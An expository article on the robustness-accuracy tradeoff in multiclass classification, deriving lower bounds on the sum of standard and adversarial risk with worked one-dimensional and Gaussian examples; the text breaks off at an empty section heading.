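# Lower bounds on the sum of standard and adversarial risk in multiclass classification, and the robustness-accuracy tradeoff

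## Clean error, worst-case error and decision regions

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed set, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Engineers fit classifiers to labelled examples and usually judge them by their error rate on new examples from the same source. Since about 2014, researchers have known that a highly accurate image classifier can fail on an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. A classifier therefore has two error rates, one on unaltered inputs and one on inputs that an adversary may shift by a small distance. Training methods that reduce the second error rate often raise the first, and researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is unavoidable.

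### Standard and adversarial risk

Write X for a random input, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, and Y for its true label, one of 1, …, k. A k-class classifier f computes a score for each label, f_1(x), …, f_k(x), and predicts the label with the largest score. The 0/1 loss is 1 when the prediction differs from the true label and 0 when the two agree, however close the scores were. Its average is the standard risk, or clean error:

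R(f) = P(f mislabels X).

This is the fraction of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The adversary may add a perturbation Δ to the input, subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until someone names the norm that measures the size of Δ. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖Δ‖₂ = √(Δ₁² + … + Δ_d²), the ℓ2 norm,

‖Δ‖_∞ = max |Δ_j|, the ℓ∞ norm.

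An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε at once, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the combined change. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031 (about 8/255) as the typical ℓ∞ budget. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, about twelve times that ℓ2 budget.

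The adversarial risk is the error rate when the adversary picks the worst perturbation for each input:

R_ε(f) = P(f mislabels X + Δ for some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε).

Adversarial risk is the probability that some shift within the budget makes the classifier give a label other than the true one. This definition, like most of the literature, keeps the true label Y fixed while the input moves. This matters near the true boundary between two classes, because a shift can move an input to where the other label would be the better answer, and the definition still counts the changed prediction as an error. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead judges the prediction on the shifted input against a reference classifier. Under that definition, a classifier with the lowest possible standard risk can also have the lowest adversarial risk.

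Every classifier f satisfies R_ε(f) ≥ R(f), because the perturbation Δ = 0 is always within the budget, so any input that f mislabels without perturbation also counts towards the adversarial risk. A larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one, so R_ε(f) never decreases as ε grows.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, counts a tie for the top score as an error, so a prediction is correct only if the true label alone has the largest score. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, do the same with two classes, where the sign of a single score determines the label and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. If ties counted as correct, a function that gave every label the same score on every input would have zero standard and adversarial risk,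 even though it wouldn't distinguish between any inputs.

### Decision regions and their cores

A classifier cuts the input space into decision regions, one for each label:

S_i(f) = {x : f_i(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ i}.

S_i is the set of inputs to which the classifier gives label i. The inequality is strict, so tied inputs belong to no region. Inside each region lies its ε-core:

core_ε(S_i) = {x : x + Δ ∈ S_i for every Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε}.

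The ε-core is what remains of a region after one peels off a layer of thickness ε along its edge, and no shift within the budget can take a point of the core out of the region. The boundary mass is the probability that an input falls outside all the cores:

D_ε(f) = P(X ∉ core_ε(S_1) ∪ … ∪ core_ε(S_k)).

It measures how often the adversary can change the prediction or force a tie, whether or not the original prediction was correct. It depends only on the shape of the decision regions and the distribution of the inputs, not on the true labels.

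For example, let the input be a single number, uniform between 0 and 10, and let a classifier give label 1 below 3, label 2 between 3 and 7, and label 3 above 7. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time at every point, so R(f) = 10%. With ε = 0.5, the inputs outside the cores are those from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 6.5 to 7.5, so D_ε(f) = 20%. The adversary can push each of these inputs to either side of the nearby decision boundary, and at least one side gives the wrong label, so the error there is 100%. In the cores the error stays at 10%, so R_ε(f) = 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%.

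Boundary mass differs from the boundary error of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, which includes only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In the example, the boundary error is 18%, because 2% of all inputs lie near a cut but already have the wrong label. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) draws the same distinction for two classes and calls the boundary mass the "boundary susceptibility probability".

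Adversarial risk equals standard risk plus boundary error. This identity holds for every classifier on every distribution, including distributions where one classifier brings both terms to zero. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) accordingly finds no fundamental tradeoff in the identity, even when it is combined with the experiments that researchers usually cite alongside it. The identity has nonetheless encouraged talk of an inherent conflict, because a designer could in principle reduce one term at the expense of the other.

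### The lowest risk that any classifier can reach

Some error is unavoidable even without an adversary, because the same input can occur with different labels. The Bayes risk is the lowest standard risk over all classifiers:

R* = min_f R(f) = 1 − E[max_i P(Y = i | X)].

A classifier that attains the minimum clean error is called a Bayes classifier. One way to construct it is to choose the most probable label at each input, which can be done separately for each input.

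Let R_ε* be the lowest adversarial risk over all classifiers. It cannot be found by choosing the best label at each point separately, because the label at one point affects the errors at every point within distance ε. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, illustrate this with three bell-curve classes on a line, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the outer two 35% each. The Bayes classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has lower adversarial risk than the Bayes classifier because it has one boundary vulnerable to perturbations instead of two.

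### Three claims under one name

Writers on the subject use "tradeoff" for at least three different claims:

- (a) The lowest adversarial risk exceeds the Bayes risk: R_ε* > R*.
- (b) No classifier minimises both risks: no f has R(f) = R* and also R_ε(f) = R_ε*.
- (c) Networks that engineers train for robustness have higher clean error than networks they train in the ordinary way.

Only (b) describes a forced choice between the two goals, so from here on "tradeoff" means only (b). In (b), "classifier" means any function of the input. Within a narrow family, such as linear classifiers, the best classifier for one risk may not be the best for the other, even if some function outside the family does well on both. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) contrast earlier work, which found accuracy and robustness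 incompatible over simple families, with their own proof of a limit on how much accuracy a robust classifier loses when the family is rich.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a simple example of a tradeoff. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε, and the true label alternates from stripe to stripe. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes, so its standard risk is 0, but its adversarial risk is 100% because the adversary can push practically every input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard risk of 50% and an adversarial risk of 50%, the lowest adversarial risk possible. Any classifier with zero standard risk has to follow the stripes, so no classifier minimises both risks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), an early and influential source of the idea, also uses a constructed distribution.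 On that distribution, any classifier with very high standard accuracy has adversarial accuracy close to zero, even though another classifier achieves reasonable values of both.

Claim (a) is much weaker. Suppose two classes of equal size have Gaussian distributions with unit variance and means +1 and −1, and let ε = 0.5. The formulas of Dobriban and colleagues give a Bayes risk of about 15.9% and a lowest adversarial risk of about 30.9%, so the adversary nearly doubles the unavoidable error. Yet the classifier that cuts at zero attains both minima, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in this example. Zhang, Peng and Yang attribute the gap R_ε* − R* to the perturbations themselves, separate from any shortcoming of the classifier.

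If the classes are unequal in size, with the class at +1 making up 20% of the data, there is a modest tradeoff between standard and adversarial risk. By the same formulas, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 11.2% and an adversarial risk of 20.8%, while the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has 13.7% and 18.6%.

Claim (c) concerns what a training procedure produces, and it can hold even when there is no tradeoff. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues prove that the classifier which picks the nearest class then makes no errors, with or without the adversary, so R* = R_ε* = 0 and (a) and (b) both fail. Training is not guaranteed to find this classifier. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which clean test accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%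 under adversarial training (training on perturbed examples), although the network fitted its training set perfectly in both cases.

Adversarial training may raise clean error partly because data is scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues show this effect in a small regression problem, with squared error in place of the 0/1 loss. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the target equals the input. The rare inputs slightly above or below a whole number have the same target as that number, so the correct function is a staircase, which is both accurate and robust. With few samples, ordinary training fits a straight line and does well on most inputs. Adversarial training has to fit flat steps around the sampled points, and the resulting staircase is inaccurate elsewhere. The extra error shrinks as samples are added, and eventually adversarial training has lower error than ordinary training. Because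 the loss is convex, the extra error cannot come from the optimiser getting stuck.

Prach and Lampert prove a harsher version for classification. Each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, which determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. Reading the tiny coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy, and applying the rule to the other coordinates gives perfect clean and robust accuracy, so the two are compatible. But there are so many possible rules that, for any sample size, one can choose the number of coordinates so that every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy. An algorithm that ignores the tiny coordinate to avoid attacks on it also averages below 51% clean accuracy.

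Clean accuracy can also suffer, regardless of sample size, because classifiers that minimize adversarial risk can differ in clean error. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, considers inputs uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, where the positive label has probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. For any ε up to 1/3, every cut between −ε and ε attains the lowest adversarial risk. The cut at zero is also a Bayes classifier. With ε = 0.2, a procedure that minimizes only adversarial risk could just as easily return the cut at 0.2, which has a clean error of 30%, compared with 25% for the cut at zero.

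A fall in clean accuracy after robust training is therefore weak evidence for a tradeoff unless one can exclude these other causes, which is sometimes possible. For example, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified language-model architectures that learn to classify from examples in their input. It proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess of clean error even with unlimited data.

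Bahmani's lower bound, R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ D_ε(f), holds for any classifier and any number of classes. It constrains the two risks of a single classifier, and its value changes with the classifier's decision regions because they determine the boundary mass D_ε(f). A tradeoff is a claim about all classifiers, so the next question is what the bound implies about whether one classifier can minimise both risks. The discussion starts with proofs that cover every classifier, followed by proofs for assumed data distributions and the rates at which the loss in accuracy shrinks with the perturbation budget ε. It then covers the lowest possible errors computed for real image datasets and measurements of trained networks.

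## A lower bound that holds for every classifier

Bahmani's bound relies on the fact that a classifier makes at least one mistake when it gives different labels to two inputs with the same true label, or the same label to two inputs with different true labels. If one input is unmodified and the adversary has shifted the other, the mistake adds to either the standard risk or the adversarial risk, so the sum of the two risks cannot be small when such mismatches are common. Bahmani first posted the argument in November 2024 and later generalised it to allow the two inputs to come from different examples.

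### An inequality for four labels

The proof represents both scores and labels as lists of k numbers. Label i is the list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and f(x) is the list of scores that the classifier computes at x. For any two such lists u and v, ℓ(u, v) is 0 if each list has a single largest entry and those entries are in the same position, and 1 otherwise. Then ℓ(f(X), Y) is the ordinary 0/1 loss, with a tie counting as an error. The same formula can also compare two predictions or two labels.

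The first inequality concerns two predictions, u and u′, and two true labels, v and v′:

ℓ(u, v) + ℓ(u′, v′) + ℓ(u, u′) ≥ ℓ(v, v′).

Every loss here is 0 or 1, so the inequality could fail only if all three losses on the left were 0 and the loss on the right were 1. But if all three are 0, then v, u, u′ and v′ all have their largest entry in the same position, so v and v′ are the same label and the loss on the right is also 0. This means that if two predictions are both correct and agree with each other, the true labels must agree.

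The same reasoning works with the predictions and the labels exchanged:

ℓ(u, v) + ℓ(u′, v′) + ℓ(v, v′) ≥ ℓ(u, u′).

If two predictions are both correct and the true labels agree, the predictions must agree.

### Lemma 1: from two examples to two risks

Bahmani's Lemma 1 applies this kind of inequality to random examples. It pairs the example (X, Y) with a second example (X′, Y′) that has the same distribution and may depend on the first in any way. For the 0/1 loss, the argument has three steps.

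1. Leave X unmodified and let the adversary shift X′ by some Δ within the budget. The two predictions are f(X) and f(X′ + Δ), and the two true labels are Y and Y′.
2. Apply both inequalities. Together they show that ℓ(f(X), Y) + ℓ(f(X′ + Δ), Y′) is at least 1 if the predictions agree and the labels differ, or if the labels agree and the predictions differ.
3. Take averages. The average of ℓ(f(X), Y) is R(f). The average of ℓ(f(X′ + Δ), Y′) is at most R_ε(f), because (X′, Y′) has the same distribution as (X, Y) and R_ε(f) is the error rate under the worst shift for each example.

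With a tie counting as a difference between predictions, the result is

R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ P(the predictions differ or the labels differ, but not both).

The lemma holds for every permitted second example and every choice of shifts, so one can look for the choice that gives the largest lower bound. For instance, suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier always answers "1". Its standard and adversarial risks are both 50%, so their sum is 100%. If the second example is independent of the first and Δ = 0, the predictions never differ and the labels differ half the time, so the lemma gives a lower bound of 50%. If the second example always comes from the opposite class, it still has the right distribution because the classes are equally common, but now the labels always differ and the lower bound rises to 100%.

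### Proposition 2: boundary mass and label disagreement

Proposition 2 follows from two choices of the second example, both of which keep X′ = X.

Start by making the second example an exact copy of the first, so that X′ = X and Y′ = Y. The labels always agree, so the lemma counts the cases in which the predictions differ. Let the adversary choose a shift that changes the prediction or forces a tie whenever such a shift exists. By the definition of the ε-core, one exists exactly when X lies in no region's core. The probability of this is the boundary mass:

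R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ D_ε(f).

Now keep the input the same, leave it unshifted, and draw Y′ afresh from the labels that occur with that input, independently of Y. The two predictions are identical, so the lemma counts the cases in which the labels differ. (If the classifier has a tie at X, both predictions are wrong and the inequality holds anyway.) Let η_i(x) be the probability that an input x has label i. Both draws produce label i with probability η_i(x)², so the label disagreement is

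P(Y ≠ Y′) = E[1 − η_1(X)² − … − η_k(X)²].

Bahmani writes this quantity as ½E‖Y − Y′‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The lists for two different labels differ by 1 in exactly two positions, so the sum is 2 and half of it is 1. If the labels are equal, the sum is 0.

The two bounds together are Proposition 2:

R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ max{D_ε(f), ½E‖Y − Y′‖₁}.

For example, if a classifier has a clean error of 5% and 30% of inputs lie outside its cores, its adversarial risk must be at least 25%.

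Label disagreement, unlike boundary mass, does not depend on the classifier or the budget. It is zero if the input always determines the label. If every input has one label 90% of the time and a second label 10% of the time, it is 18%. It is 50% with two equally likely labels and 90% with ten.

Simpler arguments give stronger versions of both halves. The adversarial risk alone is at least the boundary mass, because the adversary can produce an error at any input outside the cores, whatever the true label. The sum of the risks is also at least 2R*, because neither risk can be below the Bayes risk R*. This value is never smaller than the label disagreement. For two classes, Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that the adversarial risk exceeds R* by at least half, and at most all, of the sum of the boundary mass and the standard risk's excess over R*.

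### A bound from pairs of nearby examples

Proposition 2 uses the lemma only with X′ = X. A different choice gives a lower bound that does not involve the classifier at all. Suppose that (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) have the same distribution and that the two inputs are always within the budget of each other, so ‖X − X′‖ ≤ ε. Then the adversary can use the shift Δ = X − X′, which moves X′ exactly onto X. The two predictions are now the same prediction, and the lemma gives

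R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ P(Y ≠ Y′).

There is also a direct proof in two lines:

ℓ(f(X), Y) + max_Δ ℓ(f(X′ + Δ), Y′) ≥ ℓ(f(X), Y) + ℓ(f(X), Y′)

≥ 1 whenever Y ≠ Y′.

The first line holds because moving X′ onto X is a shift the adversary may use. The second holds because a classifier assigns only one label to each point. Averaging turns the left side into R(f) + R_ε(f).

Because both examples in a pair must have the same distribution, one unusual example can't be used many times. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 photographs contains 30 cats, each with a different dog within the budget. We can pair each of these cats with its dog, each of those dogs with its cat, and every other photograph with itself. Then 60 of the 1,000 photographs are paired with one that has a different label, so the two error rates of any classifier on this dataset add up to at least 6%.

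Suppose instead that a single cat is within the perturbation budget of each of 30 dogs. The cat can be paired with only one dog, so swapping the two gives a lower bound of only 0.2%. If the rest of the dataset causes no difficulty, no pairing could give a higher bound, because a classifier that labels everything in that neighbourhood a dog makes only one clean error and one adversarial error, both on the cat.

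The pairs can also use the uncertainty in the labels. When X′ = X, Y′ need not be independent of Y. If one label has probability 90% at an input, two independent draws of the label differ at most 19% of the time, but dependent draws can differ 20% of the time while each keeps the right probabilities.

Three examples from the previous section show how close these lower bounds come to the sum of the risks. For the input between 0 and 10 with three labels, we assume that the two less likely labels are equally common at every point. Near each cut, we pair every input with the one 0.5 away on the other side and make their labels always differ. Elsewhere, we pair each input with itself and let the labels differ 20% of the time. For the two equal Gaussian classes, we pair examples from opposite classes that are 0.5 apart wherever there are enough of both, and pair the remaining examples with themselves.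 For the stripes, we take two neighbouring stripes at a time and pair each input in one with the input exactly ε away in the other.

| Data and classifier | Boundary mass | Label disagreement | Bound from nearby pairs | Actual R(f) + R_ε(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels on a line, cuts at 3 and 7 | 20% | 18.5% | 36% | 38% |
| Two equal Gaussian classes, cut at zero | 24.2% | 22.5% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
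| Alternating stripes, Bayes classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating stripes, always "positive" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, pairing nearby examples gives a much better bound than Proposition 2, within two percentage points of the actual sum. The stripes show why a bound that does not depend on the decision regions is useful. The classifier that always answers "positive" has no decision boundary, so its boundary mass is zero. The label disagreement is also zero because the input determines the label. Proposition 2 therefore gives a lower bound of zero for this classifier, even though its risks add up to 100%. Pairing nearby examples gives a lower bound of 100% for every classifier on this distribution, and both classifiers in the table attain it.

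A similar argument bounds the adversarial risk alone. If the adversary can shift both examples, it can move two inputs that are at most 2ε apart to their midpoint, which gives 2R_ε(f) ≥ P(Y ≠ Y′) for such pairs. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, which involves matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) traces the use of optimal transport for classifier-independent bounds to work on two classes and the 0/1 loss, which researchers later extended to many classes.

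### The KL loss

Engineers usually train classifiers with a smoother loss than the 0/1 loss. One such loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) loss, compares predicted probabilities with the true label. For a known label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label. Bahmani also derives a lower bound for this loss, with a factor of 1/6 and with mean local sharpness in place of boundary mass. Mean local sharpness measures how much the predicted probabilities can change within the budget, averaged over inputs. A factor of 1/6 follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the KL loss is at least half the squared ℓ1 distance between two lists of probabilities, and the fact that (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²). Unlike the 0/1 version, this bound does not directly limit how often a classifier is wrong, because a classifier can have a lower KL loss than another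 and still make more errors. With two classes, a classifier that always gives the true label a probability of 51% makes no errors and has an average KL loss of about 0.67. A classifier that gives the true label 99% on nine inputs out of ten and 1% on the tenth has an average loss of about 0.47 but an error rate of 10%. Even minimising the adversarial version of a training loss need not minimise adversarial errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a loss "adversarially consistent" for a given data distribution if minimising its adversarial version does minimise adversarial errors.

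García Trillos and García Trillos show how to compute the lowest adversarial cross-entropy that any classifier can reach, for any number of classes. Cross-entropy is the KL loss when the true label is known. They also study a family of losses with a parameter α, which gives the 0/1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 1. Their experiments give tighter lower bounds for models trained with cross-entropy than the earlier 0/1 results.

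### Bahmani's interpretation

Bahmani interprets the bound as formalizing the intuition that robustness requires giving up some accuracy if every predictor with nearly the lowest standard risk changes sharply over short distances. For classification under the 0/1 loss, a sharp change means that a small shift in the input crosses a decision boundary. The condition is therefore that every nearly optimal classifier has small ε-cores, where size is measured by the probability that an input falls in them. Cores with a large volume do not help if they contain almost no data.

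Suppose the Bayes risk is 5% and every classifier with a standard risk of 6% or less has at least 40% of inputs outside its cores. By Proposition 2, each of these classifiers has an adversarial risk of at least 34%. An engineer who needs an adversarial risk of 20% must therefore accept a standard risk above 6%, more than one percentage point above the Bayes risk, whatever training method or network they use.

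The example assumes that some classifier can reach 20%, which Proposition 2 does not guarantee. If every other classifier also has an adversarial risk of 34% or more, giving up accuracy may gain nothing.

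## When the bound implies a tradeoff and when it does not

Whether giving up accuracy improves robustness depends on how the adversarial risks of different classifiers compare. Proposition 2 gives only a lower bound for each classifier, but direct calculation gives an exact formula for the adversarial risk with any number of classes.

### An exact formula for adversarial risk

Every input lies either in exactly one ε-core or in none. If it lies in none, the adversary can change the prediction or force a tie, so an error is always possible, whatever the true label. If it lies in the core of region S_i, the prediction is i under every shift within the budget, so the classifier is wrong under attack exactly when i is the wrong label. Let the wrong-core mass, W_ε(f), be the probability that an input lies in the core of a region with the wrong label. Then

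R_ε(f) = D_ε(f) + W_ε(f).

The standard risk includes the same mistakes inside the cores, plus any mistakes on unmodified inputs outside them. If N_ε(f) is the probability of a mistake outside the cores, then R = W_ε + N_ε, and substituting this into the formula gives

R_ε(f) = R(f) + D_ε(f) − N_ε(f).

N_ε cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed either R or D_ε. Therefore

max{R, D_ε} ≤ R_ε ≤ R + D_ε,

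R + max{R, D_ε} ≤ R + R_ε ≤ 2R + D_ε.

The classifier in the previous section has a clean error of 5% and a boundary mass of 30%, so these inequalities put its adversarial risk between 30% and 35%. Proposition 2 gave only a lower bound of 25%. The range is never wider than the clean error, so the adversarial risk equals the boundary mass when a classifier makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues call the standard risk "natural error", and their boundary error is D_ε − N_ε in this notation. For the two equal Gaussian classes with ε = 0.5 and a cut at zero, their decomposition splits the adversarial risk of 30.9% into 15.9% natural error and 15.0% boundary error. Splitting the same risk into boundary mass and wrong-core mass gives 24.2% and 6.7%.

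In symbols, the two-class theorem of Zhang, Peng and Yang from the previous section is

½{(R − R*) + D_ε} ≤ R_ε − R* ≤ (R − R*) + D_ε.

The upper bound is the inequality R_ε ≤ R + D_ε with R* subtracted from both sides, so it holds for any number of classes. The lower bound depends on having only two classes. At an input outside the cores, the attack always succeeds, while the Bayes classifier is right with the probability of the most likely label. The difference between the two error rates is that probability, which is at least 1/2 with two classes but can be as low as 1/k with k classes. The same point-by-point argument then gives a factor of 1/k instead of 1/2, for classifiers without ties. No larger factor works for every distribution, because if all k labels are equally likely at every input and no input lies in a core, the adversarial risk is 100% and the Bayes risk is 1 − 1/k, so the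 difference is exactly 1/k of the boundary mass.

The two-class theorem can be sharper than max{R, D_ε} when labels are noisy. For the Gaussian classes, it gives a lower bound of 28.0% on the adversarial risk, while max{R, D_ε} gives 24.2%. When R* = 0, the theorem is never sharper, because the larger of two numbers is at least their average.

### Label disagreement and the nearest-neighbour rule

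Label disagreement, the other term in Proposition 2, adds nothing to the simpler bound R + R_ε ≥ 2R*, because it never exceeds 2R*.

This comparison goes back to work on the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest labelled example. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, showed that with unlimited data the rule errs at most twice as often as the Bayes classifier. With that much data, the closest example is practically at the same point as the new input, so its label is a second, independent draw from the same label probabilities. The rule errs whenever the two draws differ, so its error rate is the label disagreement.

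The textbook chapter *Nonparametric Techniques* gives the proof for any number of classes. Let e(x) be the probability that the Bayes classifier errs at x. For a fixed e(x), two draws differ most often when the other k − 1 labels share this probability equally, which gives

1 − η_1(x)² − … − η_k(x)² ≤ 2e(x) − (k/(k − 1)) e(x)².

Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the average of a square is at least the square of the average, gives

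P(Y ≠ Y′) ≤ R*(2 − (k/(k − 1)) R*) ≤ 2R*.

The first inequality is an equality when all labels except the most likely one are equally likely and the Bayes classifier's error rate is the same at every input. Cover and Hart assumed some smoothness in the distribution so that they could treat the nearest example as a second draw at the same input. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed these smoothness assumptions for two classes. The comparison between label disagreement and 2R* does not depend on them, because it holds at each input separately.

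Label disagreement is also never less than R*, so replacing it with 2R* at most doubles the bound. Every classifier satisfies

R + R_ε ≥ R* + max{R*, D_ε},

which is at least as strong as Proposition 2 in every case.

### Three classes on a line

A small example with ε = 0.1 shows how these quantities behave when there is a tradeoff. The input is a number between 0 and 3, and its true label is A up to 1, B from 1 to 2, and C above 2. Class A has 60% of the inputs, B has 10% and C has 30%, spread evenly within each interval. The input determines the label, so R* = 0.

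Cutting at 1 and 2 gives no clean errors. The inputs outside the cores lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between 1.9 and 2.1. They make up 6% + 1% + 1% + 3% = 11% of the data, so the adversarial risk is 11%.

Moving both cuts 0.1 into class B, to 1.1 and 1.9, makes the classifier mislabel the B inputs between 1 and 1.1 and between 1.9 and 2, which are 2% of the data. But no shift within the budget can now take an A or C input across a cut. The inputs outside the cores all belong to class B and make up 4% of the data, and the adversarial risk falls to 4%.

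A third classifier has a single cut at 1.5 and never predicts B. Its boundary mass is only 2%, but another 8% of inputs belong to class B and lie deep inside the regions it assigns to A and C.

| | Cuts at 1 and 2 | Cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 | One cut at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard risk, R | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Boundary mass, D_ε | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong-core mass, W_ε | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Boundary error | 11% | 2% | 0% |
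| Adversarial risk, R_ε | 11% | 4% | 10% |
| **Actual sum, R + R_ε** | **11%** | **6%** | **20%** |
| Lower bound: Proposition 2 | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| Lower bound: 2R* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower bound: nearby pairs | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Lower bound: R + max{R, D_ε} | 11% | 6% | 20% |
| Upper bound: 2R + D_ε | 11% | 8% | 22% |

The bound from nearby pairs uses the B inputs within 0.1 of another class, which make up 2% of the data. Each is paired with a different A or C input, so the pairs contain 4% of the data in total.

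No classifier has an adversarial risk below 4%. The B inputs within 0.2 of another class make up 4% of the data, and because A and C are denser than B, we can pair each of these inputs with its own A or C input within 0.2. By the midpoint argument from the previous section, every classifier gets at least one member of each pair wrong under attack. The cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 therefore have the lowest possible adversarial risk.

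A classifier with no clean errors must give the true label at almost every input, so it has the same vulnerable strips as the cuts at 1 and 2, and its adversarial risk is at least 11%. No classifier can have both 0% clean error and 4% adversarial risk, so there is a tradeoff.

Each additional increase in clean error brings a smaller reduction in adversarial risk. Moving only the cut between A and B raises the clean error to 1% and lowers the adversarial risk from 11% to 6%, because it protects a strip of the densest class. Moving the cut between B and C as well adds another percentage point of clean error but lowers the adversarial risk by only two points. Moving the cuts further increases both risks. For example, cuts at 1.2 and 1.8 give a clean error of 4% and an adversarial risk of 6%.

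### The exact condition

A tradeoff exists exactly when every classifier with R = R* has adversarial risk above R_ε*. By the exact formula, a less accurate classifier has lower adversarial risk than a Bayes classifier if it reduces boundary mass by more than it increases wrong-core mass. In the example, moving the cuts to 1.1 and 1.9 reduces boundary mass by seven percentage points and adds no wrong-core mass.

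A large boundary mass does not by itself imply a tradeoff. If each of the three classes has a third of the inputs and ε is still 0.1, the cuts at 1 and 2 still make no clean errors, but their boundary mass and adversarial risk rise to 13.3%. Pairing B inputs with A and C inputs as before shows that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 13.3%. The cuts at 1 and 2 therefore minimize both standard and adversarial risk, and there is no tradeoff.

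This qualifies Bahmani's interpretation, in which robustness requires giving up accuracy when the nearly optimal classifiers have small cores. The accurate classifier's cores are smaller with equal classes, where they contain 86.7% of the inputs, than with unequal classes, where they contain 89%. But the tradeoff occurs only with unequal classes, because that is the only case in which a less accurate classifier has a lower adversarial risk.

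Increasing the budget can create a tradeoff even with equal classes. At ε = 0.25, the parts of class B that are within 2ε of another class meet in the middle. From that budget upward, the adversary can pair every B input with an input from A or C, so a classifier that withstands every attack on A and C misclassifies all of B under attack. At ε = 0.3, the cuts at 1 and 2 have an adversarial risk of 40%, while a single cut at 1.5 has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 33.3%.

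In this sense the most robust classifier sacrifices class B, but it can still predict B. With the original unequal classes and ε = 0.3, the single cut at 1.5 has standard and adversarial risks of 10% each. Cuts at 1.3 and 1.7 have the same adversarial risk but a standard risk of 6%, because they label the middle of the B interval correctly when there is no attack.

Label noise raises the risks without removing the tradeoff. In the example with unequal classes and ε = 0.1, if each input has its interval's own label with probability 90% and each of the other two labels with probability 5%, the Bayes risk is 10%. Label disagreement is 1 − 0.9² − 2 × 0.05² = 18.5%, which is slightly below 2R* = 20% and is the largest disagreement possible with three labels and a Bayes risk of 10%. The classifier with cuts at 1 and 2 now has a standard risk of 10% and an adversarial risk of 19.9%. Moving the cuts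 to 1.1 and 1.9 raises the standard risk to 11.7% and lowers the adversarial risk to 13.6%. Proposition 2 gives a lower bound of 18.5% on the sum of the two risks for both classifiers, and the actual sums are 29.9% for the first and 25.3% for the second.

### Accuracy lost through the choice of objective

With equal classes and ε = 0.1, training can still lose accuracy even though the loss is avoidable. Cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 have the same adversarial risk as cuts at 1 and 2, but a clean error of 6.7%. A procedure that minimises only adversarial risk could return either classifier, as in Frank's example.

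Some weighted objectives actively favour the worse one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues suggest that a designer may want to give the natural error and the boundary error different weights. The cuts at 1 and 2 have a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 13.3%, while the cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 have 6.7% of each. If the boundary error has any weight λ greater than 1, the cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 score better, although they are less accurate and no more robust. Rewriting the objective shows why:

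R + λ(R_ε − R) = λR_ε − (λ − 1)R.

When λ > 1, the standard risk has a negative weight, so an additional clean error improves the score if the adversarial risk stays the same.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues derive from their split, avoids this problem. Its second term compares the predictions at the original and shifted inputs and ignores the true label, so it acts as a substitute for boundary mass rather than boundary error. Moving the cuts from 1 and 2 to 1.1 and 1.9 leaves the boundary mass at 13.3%, so a penalty on boundary mass does not favour this move. A heavy enough penalty still favours a classifier that gives every input the same label, since it has no boundary mass. Zhang, Xing and colleagues note that, on the striped distribution from the first section, their objective leads to this constant classifier at one extreme of its tuning parameter and to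 the Bayes classifier at the other.

### Shifts that change the true label

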